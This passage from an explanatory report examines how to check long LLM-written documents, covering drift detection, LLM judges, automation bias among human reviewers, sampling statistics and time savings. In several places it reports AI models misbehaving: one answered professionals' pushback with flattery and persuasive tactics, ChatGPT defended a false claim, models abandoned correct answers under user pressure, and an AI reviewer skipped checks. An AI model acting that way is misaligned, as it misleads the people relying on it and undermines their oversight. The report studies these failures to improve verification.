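The model's reasoning became more uniform as its answers got worse. Agreement between the final answers fell, but slowly and mostly after accuracy had collapsed. Between turns 6 and 15, agreement rose while accuracy halved.

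The warehouse example shows that a model can be consistent and wrong. After the model wrongly puts the stock at 35 crates, all three attempts start from that figure and give 75 instead of 65. Their reasoning is nearly identical and no step contradicts another, because the mistake is in the starting number.

Asking again is a reasonable test for guesses but a poor one for errors carried over from earlier replies. Kalai and colleagues' check succeeded by comparing two answers to the same short factual question. Those answers were guesses from the models' parameters, and separate guesses often differ. In a long chat, the wrong value can already be in the transcript, and every attempt copies it.

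Differing answers are still a useful warning. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes how Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research supported various hypotheses and got different answers when they repeated a question. Its accuracy was 60% better than chance in both 2024 and 2025, or about 80% on true-or-false questions.

A better test for inherited errors would be to ask the question again without the transcript. The analyst could paste the trial report into a new chat, ask for the enrolment and compare the two answers. Şenol recommends such comparisons but did not test whether differing answers give early warning of errors.

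### How large a drop one chat can reveal

Even a monitor that knew which answers were right would struggle to detect a decline within one chat. Suppose it tracks the share of correct answers over the last W turns, pooled over m similar chats, and raises an alarm when the share gets too low. Şenol shows that it can reliably detect a drop in accuracy of size δ only if

δ ≥ (z_{1−α} σ_0 + z_β σ_1) / √(mW).

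Here α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, β is the desired chance of catching a real drop, and z_q is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. Accuracy is p_0 before the drop and p_1 = p_0 − δ after it. The standard deviations σ_0 = √(p_0(1 − p_0)) and σ_1 = √(p_1(1 − p_1)) measure how much single answers vary by chance before and after the drop.

Take one chat, a window of 20 turns, a starting accuracy of 80%, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Then σ_0 is 0.4, and the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. Since σ_1 depends on δ, the solution takes some trial and error. With δ = 0.24, accuracy after the drop is 0.56 and σ_1 is about 0.496, which gives

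(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.496) / √20 ≈ 0.24.

In a single chat, accuracy would have to fall from 80% to 56% before the monitor could reliably detect the drop. Pooling six chats reduces the smallest detectable drop from 24 percentage points to about 10, and pooling 18 reduces it to about 5.

These figures assume that the monitor checks only once. If it checks at every turn from 34 to 100, it has 67 chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold. The smallest detectable drops are then 0.38 for one chat, 0.15 for six and 0.09 for 18. The formula also treats answers as independent, but errors cluster, which would make the drops harder to detect. When Şenol simulated the detectors used in the study, they needed a drop of about 0.5 to detect it in a single chat. The planned increases in difficulty had lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3.

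A company that runs thousands of similar chats can pool them, but the analyst has only one memo. Someone would also have to mark every answer as right or wrong, which is the work the monitor was supposed to save.

A detector that doesn't need marked answers still has to learn what normal looks like from chats that are going well, but in these dialogues accuracy started falling in the first few turns, even when the questions stayed easy. Şenol removed that early decline by giving the models the verified record of the current state. A rule based on coherence then raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 Llama-3 dialogues whose difficulty changed, and in 16 of 18 for Gemma 3. But it also raised an alarm when the difficulty stayed the same, in 6 of 12 dialogues for Llama-3 and 3 of 12 for Gemma 3.

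### Measuring the model's uncertainty

Şenol did not test two further signals, both based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_n ln p_n).

For token entropy, the p's are the model's probabilities for the next token. H is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. According to Şenol, an earlier system called ERGO rebuilds the prompt when token entropy jumps. ERGO therefore needs the model's probabilities, which ordinary chat applications don't usually display.

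To calculate semantic entropy, software samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and uses each group's share as a probability. If five out of ten answers are 65 crates and five are 75, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If all ten are 75, the entropy is 0, even though 75 is wrong. Like repeating a question, semantic entropy should therefore be better at revealing guesses than errors copied from the transcript. It might still have risen somewhat in Şenol's dialogues, where agreement between final answers eventually fell.

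### Asking the model to check itself

Models can recognise some of their own mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new chat, but each question was about a single fact. In Song's test with whole documents, Claude Opus 4.6 found only about a quarter of the planted errors.

Challenging the model is not a reliable test either, because some models defend their mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasive tactics such as flattery. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026), Earp recounts asking ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado had won the prize. ChatGPT made a false claim about recent history and then defended it.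 Earp could tell something was wrong because he had just read about her prize in a newspaper.

Other models give in too easily. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models gave up 93% of their wrong answers when the user simply asserted a different one, but also 76% of their right answers. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong and that these rates apply. The chance that an answer was wrong, given that the model abandoned it, is then

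(0.10 × 0.93) / (0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.76) ≈ 0.12.

The analyst would have learned almost nothing, since the chance was 10% before she objected.

Checking works better when it uses outside information. The web-building models in *FronTalk* lost far fewer features when they could test the site and see what failed. *HalluHard* provides a more direct comparison, between two automatic checkers of factual claims. The older one, SAFE, uses only the short excerpts that a search engine displays, while Fan and colleagues' judge can open the full documents. The judge agreed with people on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. In about half of the cases where only the judge was right, SAFE had lacked the relevant passage. For example, SAFE rejected a claim about rare particle decays that the cited review article supported, because the excerpts described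 the article only in general terms.

Asking the model to quote the trial report is better than asking "Are you sure?", because the analyst can search the report for the quoted sentence herself.

She could also ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims a model rates as 90% certain are true. Kalai and colleagues' penalty scores suggest that models can predict their own errors only roughly. A model could also be very confident that the trial enrolled 4,100 people because the figure appears throughout the transcript.

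### What a judge's agreement with people means

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can check hundreds of claims quickly. To find out how good theirs was, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students took about ten hours. The judge's web searches for ten answers cost 11 cents, plus the cost of running the model. The table shows how often the verdicts matched, in per cent:

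| Who is compared | Is the citation correct? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| Fan and colleagues' judge with the students | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0 | 81.8 |

The 97.0% comes from comparing the judge with the students' consensus, which is easier to match than one student's separate verdict, so it does not mean that the judge was better than a person at checking citations. The sample is also so small that the difference between 87.9% and 84.9% amounts to three or four claims.

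In a second test, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on citations and 86% of those on content. The judge wrongly rejected a real appeal court decision because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. It also wrongly accepted a claim about how trademark law treats puns, although the cited opinion, on the name "Fish-Fri", did not set out such a general rule. The students disagreed with each other for similar reasons, since one wanted the claim's wording to appear in the source and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

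Agreement of 88% sounds reassuring, but it doesn't reveal how many errors the judge would miss. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong, m the miss rate (the share of real errors that the checker fails to notice) and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Then

agreement = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − f).

If half of the claims are wrong, a judge that agrees with people on 88% of the claims misses at most 24% of the errors. If only 5% are wrong, a judge with the same agreement could miss any share of the errors, from none to all. It would still agree with people 88% of the time if it missed every error and wrongly flagged 7% of the sound claims, and 95% of the time if it approved every claim.

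When errors are very common, a judge that rejects every claim will often agree with people. On HalluHard's research questions, every model without web search failed on at least 75% of its claims, so such a judge would agree with people on roughly 75% or more of them.

Rare errors also make the judge's warnings less informative. Suppose that the judge misses 12% of the errors and wrongly flags 12% of the sound claims. The table shows what it would do with the memo's 200 claims:

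| Wrong claims in the memo | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52.8 | 7.2 | 16.8 | 76% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 22.8 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 23.8 | 7% |

With ten wrong claims, the analyst would have to check about 32 flags to find nine errors. That is still much less work than checking all 200 claims, so a judge with these rates would be well worth using. But Fan and colleagues' agreement figures don't show that their judge has these rates. The analyst could estimate the miss rate by planting known errors in a copy of the memo and counting how many the judge finds, although real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

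Judges are more reliable at listing the claims to check. Fan and colleagues' software found all 120 claims that both students had identified, plus seven valid ones that at least one student had missed, and it wrongly included only one. Neither the list nor the verdicts would show that the memo omits the largest trial.

### Readers without specialist knowledge

A colleague from another department might notice a contradiction or an unclear sentence, but catching a factual error takes suspicion, a check, and a willingness to act on the result. Analysis Group (2026), an economics consultancy, describes a review of research on chatbot users that similarly separates scepticism, verification and reliance. According to the review, studies often confuse the three.

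People's scepticism about an answer depends partly on how it sounds. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list, received a false answer and rated the chatbot's credibility. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the information was absurd, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

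The experiment also varied how participants could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and some had no way to check. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may already have been more suspicious, so the effect of checking is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a small warning below a chat window does little.

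Research on tone is mixed. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its invented answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm chatbot made people agree with wrong answers more often. Politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different things, so these results may be compatible. Yazan and colleagues also found that some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, even though everyone had fact-checking tools. An organisation therefore can't assume that a reviewer will check a memo just because the tools are there.

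Readers notice quality to some extent. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, reports that participants rated accurate AI answers to medical questions highest, but rated inaccurate ones about the same as doctors' answers. They also couldn't tell which answers came from doctors.

A model's answer can also reduce the reader's own doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions, chosen so that the AI advice was wrong. With this advice available, almost nobody declined. People answered more questions but were right only about a third as often as those without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made people more careful, though they still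 declined far less often than people without AI. A reviewer who faces consequences for missing an error should do better than a casual reader, but the model's answer would probably still influence them.

Finding a model helpful is no evidence that it is accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs.

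References can make errors harder for a lay reader to notice, because they look like proof. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. None of the 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list.

Most of these experiments used short exchanges and participants with little at stake, so a careful analyst may well do better. But specific knowledge can matter more than care. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes having Claude summarise his study of poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary included a claim that poetry improves memory by 27%, although the study had not measured memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the paper.

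### Checks that a machine can complete

Some checks need neither an expert nor a reader's judgement. Anyone could have caught Illingworth's error by searching the paper for "27%", which does not appear in it. The summary also gave the publication year as 2019 instead of 2018, so a strict comparison with the journal's record would have raised a warning. The paper does exist, so confirming only that would not have helped.

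The same search works for the memo. If the analyst looks for "4,100" in the trial report and finds nothing, she knows the figure needs attention. The search is less useful if the report says that 4,100 people were invited and 1,400 of them enrolled, because the number then appears in the report but refers to something else.

Software can also redo the arithmetic, but this is a reliable check only after someone has compared the inputs with their sources. Suppose the trial recorded 28 deaths, and the memo divides by 4,100 to report 6.8 deaths per thousand participants. A spreadsheet would confirm the division, but the enrolment figure is wrong, and the correct rate is 20 per thousand.

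Running a program exposes many of the parts that the model made up. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a standard Python function with a made-up option for ignoring comments. Python stops with an error when it reaches that line. Tests can also check whether the program gives the right output for known cases. But a program that counts some patients twice can still pass its tests if none of them includes a patient who appears in two files.

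Mathematics allows the most complete check. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof written in its language follows from the definitions and earlier results, so a reader doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because the checker also accepts a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

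These checks settle different questions and leave different work for people:

| Check | What it can establish | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a citation | The source exists and its details are correct | Whether it supports the claim |
| Searching for a figure or quotation | The words or numbers are in the source | Whether they refer to the same thing |
| Recomputing a sum | The arithmetic is correct | Whether the inputs and formula are right |
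| Running code with tests | The program works on the tested cases | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Checking a formal proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the statement is the intended one |

For the memo, the analyst can have software list the 200 claims, look up every citation, search the reports for every figure and recalculate every total. She can investigate most of the mismatches without medical training. But she needs someone who knows the field to judge whether a trial followed people long enough to detect a fall in deaths, or whether its results apply to people over 60.

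## How much checking is enough

Software can look up the memo's citations and redo its arithmetic, but an expert still has to judge what the sources mean. The hours this takes and the number of errors that remain depend on the number of claims, the share that are wrong, the time needed to check each claim, the share of errors the expert misses and the harm a remaining error would do.

### The time for a full check

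The two postgraduate students who tested Fan and colleagues' automatic judge checked a little over 120 claims about research papers in around ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim. At that speed, the memo's 200 claims would take one expert

200 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes,

or about 17 hours. It is unclear whether each student worked for ten hours or the two took ten hours between them. If they shared the time, each spent about two and a half minutes per claim, and the memo would take a little over eight hours.

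The students had to understand a paper before they could judge whether it supported a claim. An expert who has already read a trial report can check a second claim about it much faster. Other claims take longer than five minutes to check, such as the claim that a trial followed people long enough to detect a fall in deaths.

Even a full check leaves some errors in. If a memo has N claims, a share e of them are wrong, and the expert has a miss rate of m, the expected number of remaining errors is

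N × e × m.

Suppose 5% of the memo's claims, or ten, are wrong. An expert who misses 20% of errors leaves two in the memo, and one who misses 70% leaves seven.

### How many errors experts miss

A miss rate of 70% is realistic in some settings. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, a miss rate of 65 to 75%. The physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. The physicians' task was to answer patients, so an expert looking for errors would probably do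 better.

One reason for such results is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the percentages of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

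| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. An analyst who checks the first ten claims in a memo and finds them correct is in a similar position to these radiologists after their first ten mammograms.

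AI can mislead experts even when they form their own view first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved across an important threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

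Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given access to correct answers. Specific warnings may work better than training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases, and ChatGPT's advice was wrong in three of them. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

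A reviewer may miss errors by not looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this by having an AI model review short financial briefs of nine figures each. In 30% of the drafts, one figure was wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model corrected every wrong figure before the brief went out. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed. The experiment covers one AI model and no people, but the physicians who sent drafts unedited may have made the same mistake.

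Human review can also be very effective. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are probably easier to notice than a plausible but wrong trial result. Because results vary so much, an organisation can't assume a miss rate for its own experts, but it can estimate one by planting errors in the text they check, as it could for an automatic judge.

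### When a check pays for itself

Checking a claim is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the time spent. The check finds an error with probability e(1 − m). If an error left in costs c, and t is the time for the check, the check pays when

e × (1 − m) × c > t.

This leaves out the time to correct the error. With checks of five minutes, the table shows how much an error would have to cost, measured in working time:

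| Share of claims that are wrong | Expert misses 20% of errors | Expert misses 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 5% | 2.1 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1% | 10.4 hours | 27.8 hours |

Some claims in the memo are worth checking at almost any error rate, and others are hardly worth checking at all. A wrong death rate could lead the minister to fund a programme that doesn't work, which would be a far greater loss than 28 hours, whereas a wrong volume number in a citation might waste a few minutes of someone's time.

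Lijo applies similar reasoning to how long a reviewer should spend on a whole draft. In this model, a draft has at most one serious error, and each extra minute of looking has the same chance of finding it if it is still there. Let q be the chance that the draft contains an error, κ the average time it takes to find one, R the time to repair it and c the cost of missing it. The best checking time is then

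V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R).

Below an error rate of q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and c at 10 hours, q₀ is 0.85%. At these values, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on a draft from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and less than one minute if the model is wrong 1% of the time.

In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, because the reviewer spends less time checking when the model improves. A better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. This result depends on the assumption about how errors are found, and in Lijo's simulations, the formula fails under other assumptions.

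The reviewer also has to know how often the model is wrong. When the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to assume a high one. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the model is ten times as reliable as it is loses about 33 minutes per draft, counting the extra errors, while one who thinks it is a tenth as reliable loses only 7.

### What a clean sample supports

Checking a random sample costs less than checking everything. Suppose that a share p of a model's claims are wrong and an expert checks n of them, chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no errors is

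(1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, the chance falls below 5% once n reaches 59, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048. An expert who checks 59 claims and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. To support a rate below 1%, the sample has to reach 299, since 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495. In general,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is about 3/p when p is small. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 5% or more, a clean sample of this size would turn up less than 5% of the time.

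If an expert finds one error in a sample of 59 claims, the sample supports only an error rate below about 8%. To allow for one error and still support a rate below 5%, the expert has to plan a sample of 93 from the start.

The calculation also assumes that the expert notices every error in the sample. If the expert misses 70% of errors, finding none in 59 claims supports only an error rate below 16.5%. The expert would have to check 199 claims and find no errors to support a rate below 5%.

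These formulas describe a model that produces a very large number of claims. The memo has only 200, so the sample uses up a noticeable part of it, and the chance of finding nothing falls a little faster. If the memo contains four errors, the chance that a sample of n claims misses all of them is

(200 − n)(199 − n)(198 − n)(197 − n) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197).

At n = 104 this is 5.1%, and at n = 105 it is 4.9%. The expert therefore has to check 105 claims, more than half of the memo, for a 95% chance of meeting even one of the four errors. The same calculation for other numbers of errors gives:

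| Errors in the memo | Claims to check | Time at five minutes each | Errors left outside the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 15.8 hours | 0.05 |
| 2 | 155 | 12.9 hours | 0.45 |
| 4 | 105 | 8.8 hours | 1.9 |
| 10 | 51 | 4.3 hours | 7.5 |
| 20 | 27 | 2.3 hours | 17.3 |

Checking a sample of claims is a good way to discover that a memo is bad, but a poor way to show that it is nearly perfect. If 20 claims are wrong, a little over two hours of checking will probably be enough to show that the memo is bad, and the analyst can send the whole memo back. Errors outside the sample remain uncorrected. If the memo has four errors and the analyst checks 105 claims, the chance of finding all four is only 7%.

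Samples are more useful for deciding how much to trust a model on repeated work of the same kind. In Lijo's experiment, the model that wrote the financial briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them, which supports an error rate below 2.1%. At the stated costs, a full check was worth its cost only if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error, so the reviews could have been skipped.

### When errors come in groups

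Errors in long chats tend to cluster, so a sample is less informative if the expert checks claims in groups, for instance by opening one report and checking all the claims that depend on it.

Count a wrong claim as 1 and a right one as 0. Let σ² be the variance of one claim and r the correlation between two claims in the same group. The total for a group of k claims then has the variance

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)r].

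If the claims were independent, the variance would be kσ². The factor in brackets, called the design effect, shows how much larger the sample has to be to give equally precise results. With 20 claims per group and a correlation of 0.1, it is

1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

So the expert would need to check about 171 claims instead of 59, or 867 instead of 299. Checking 59 claims in groups is worth checking about 20 independent ones, so if the expert finds no errors, they can conclude only that the error rate is below about 14%. These figures are approximate because the design effect describes variance, not the exact chance of finding no errors in a sample.

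Lijo's 140 clean briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, seven briefs per set. If errors within a set had a correlation of 0.1, the briefs would support an error rate below 3.4%, still under the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. If the correlation were 0.5, the limit would be 8.2%, and skipping the review would no longer be justified. The reviewer has to estimate the correlation from other work, because a sample with no errors gives no information about it.

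For a single memo, the expert can avoid the penalty by drawing claims at random from all 200, because the table for the memo holds however its errors are arranged. This takes longer because almost every claim may require opening a different report. Drawing at random from one chat doesn't help with conclusions about future memos, which require samples from several chats.

### Which claims to check in full

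A sample limits the average error rate, but the minister's decision may depend on a few particular claims. Suppose that the recommendation rests on 12 claims, including the fall in deaths, the price of the test and the number of false alarms. After 59 clean checks, the error rate could still be nearly 5%. If it were 5% and errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 12 was wrong would be

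1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46.

The expert should check every claim that would change the recommendation if it were wrong. This includes the inputs to calculations, because a figure such as cost per life saved depends on every number used to calculate it. The expert can check just a sample of the claims that only give background.

If 30 of the memo's claims matter in this way, the expert can check all 30 and a random 59 of the other 170. At five minutes each, these 89 claims would take about seven and a half hours, compared with 17 hours for the whole memo. If the 59 are all correct, the expert can be 95% confident that the 170 background claims contain no more than six errors. If any are wrong, the expert should look for the cause and check everything else that came from the same source or the same part of the chat.

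The analyst shouldn't let the model choose the 30 claims. If the model based its recommendation on a mistake, it would probably leave that mistake off the list.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

All 200 claims in the memo could be true and its recommendation still wrong, because it leaves out the largest trial. Checking the sentences in a document doesn't reveal what it leaves out. *For the record* gives this as the reason omissions may be especially hard to notice in medical notes.

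Omissions are also common. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records. Among the inaccuracies they reported, missing or confusing information was more common than hallucinations.

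*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that notes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients had described, and suggests concentrating on these when a full review isn't possible. In the memo, the equivalents might be trials that found no benefit, harms from the test and the number of people who dropped out. This is a guess, since the study covered notes of appointments.

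To find omissions, the expert has to start from the sources. She can list the relevant trials and their main results before reading the memo, then compare her list with it. At two minutes a page, reading all 375 pages would take 12.5 hours, although some of that reading would also help her check the claims. If there isn't enough time, she can read only the summary and main results of each trial. She also needs to search for relevant trials that aren't in the documents the analyst pasted into the chat.

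The memo can also answer the wrong question. It might report accurately that the test finds more cancers when the minister needs to know whether it prevents deaths. Or it might express the benefit as "30% fewer deaths" without saying that deaths fall from 10 to 7 per 10,000 people. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal either problem. The expert can notice them by rereading the minister's request and writing down what a complete answer would contain.

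The analyst should check separately for instructions that the model has dropped. She should collect her standing instructions from the original messages, because a summary of the chat may have lost some, and check the memo against each one. For the rule from turn 2, she should confirm that every trial in the memo has a published protocol. A trial without one can be real and correctly described, so checking the claims about it would not reveal the problem.

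### When the expert is wrong

Experts also reject correct answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers initially thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they checked with the physicists who had supplied those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was right in every case.

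*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports another case. Experts re-examined six physics benchmarks, and 63% of the error cases they audited came from faults in the benchmarks.

The better the model, the more often a disagreement will come from the expert's mistake. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of questions and the expert on 6%, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 8%, and the model will be wrong in only about a quarter of those cases. If both make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

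Experts also disagree with one another when a task has no exact answer. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts compared a model's work with a professional's and agreed with each other 71% of the time (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). When a second group reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost such a comparison, they judged the model's version better in 23% of their ratings.

When the expert and the model disagree about a trial, the expert should go back to the trial report and record the passage that settles the question. Deferring to the model would be automation bias again. If the recommendation depends on a disputed judgement, a second expert should assess it without knowing which answer came from the model.

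### How much time remains saved

Headlines about AI and productivity often count only the time a model takes to produce a draft. GPT-5 finished the GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but the draft is only the first step. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task, the model about 4.5, and an expert 109 minutes to review the result. Experts preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time. If the professional reviews the draft and redoes the task whenever the draft isn't good enough, the expected time is

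4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

This makes the work only 1.12 times as fast as doing it unaided, a saving of 44 minutes. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the comparisons, the same procedure was slower than working without a model. The method breaks even when the share of good drafts, w, satisfies

w = (4.5 + 109) / 404 ≈ 0.28.

Better models save more time, but the saving has a limit. If 80% of drafts were good enough, the work would be about twice as fast. Lijo calculates that even with perfect drafts, it would be only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

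These figures could understate the time saved, because a professional can often repair a weak draft without starting again. They could also overstate it, because the 109 minutes come from experts comparing pieces of work, which may take less time than checking every figure, and the calculation assumes that they missed nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which accounted for roughly 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's failures. If a catastrophic mistake got through in one task out of a hundred, and each one wasted more than 73 hours, the average saving of 44 minutes would disappear.

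More recent measurements suggest a moderate time saving. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 220 tasks and records of experts working with Claude models. Experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, including prompting, waiting, review and correction, though some tasks took longer. Different people worked with and without AI, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. The work done with AI was also harder for another AI model to match than the work of unaided experts, which suggests that the experts with AI had not saved time by lowering quality.

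METR (2026) found that AI made experienced software developers 19% slower in early 2025. In a later experiment, ten of the same developers were 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones were 4% faster, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR believes the true gain is larger, because many developers avoided the study or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Short tasks leave little time to save. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, but that reviewing them may offset the gain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes drafts with errors and unnecessary detail that give physicians more to edit. According to C4TBH, which carries an excerpt about the same research, editing a draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

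Working faster can also mean making more mistakes. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes at the price of 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks, so AI paid off only if a wrong answer cost less than

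11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes.

### When unaided work is cheaper

Using a model is worthwhile only if the time it saves, after prompting, checking and corrections, outweighs the expected harm from any extra errors. The comparison has to allow for human mistakes too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians noted 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries of patient records and 12 in those written by other clinicians.

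Someone has to read the trial reports with or without the model, so this comparison leaves out that time. Suppose that the 60 turns take five hours and that a person who knows the reports could write the memo in 15 hours. Checking 89 claims brings the total with the model to about 12.5 hours, a saving of two and a half. Checking all 200 brings it to almost 22 hours, nearly seven more than writing the memo unaided. If the unaided memo also needs an expert's check, as a high-stakes memo usually would, the comparison is more favourable to the model.

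A model is least likely to be worth using for work that takes longer to check than to do. An analyst who has just read a trial report might write a paragraph about it in 20 minutes. If a model's version contains six claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking the paragraph takes 30 minutes. The same problem arises when a model gives only the result of a calculation, because an expert may have to redo the whole calculation to check it. Asking the model to show each step and quote the passage that supports each claim can reduce the checking time, and the analyst can try this on a few paragraphs before deciding whether to use the model for the rest.

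## What high-stakes fields require and what has gone wrong

Some professions require checks regardless of how much time skipping them would save. A US lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and the standards for systematic reviews of medical trials call for two people to extract the results. Most of these rules are older than chatbots. Despite such rules, lawyers, consultants, scientists and police have all failed to catch material that a model made up, and the courts have documented these failures best.

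### Invented cases in court filings

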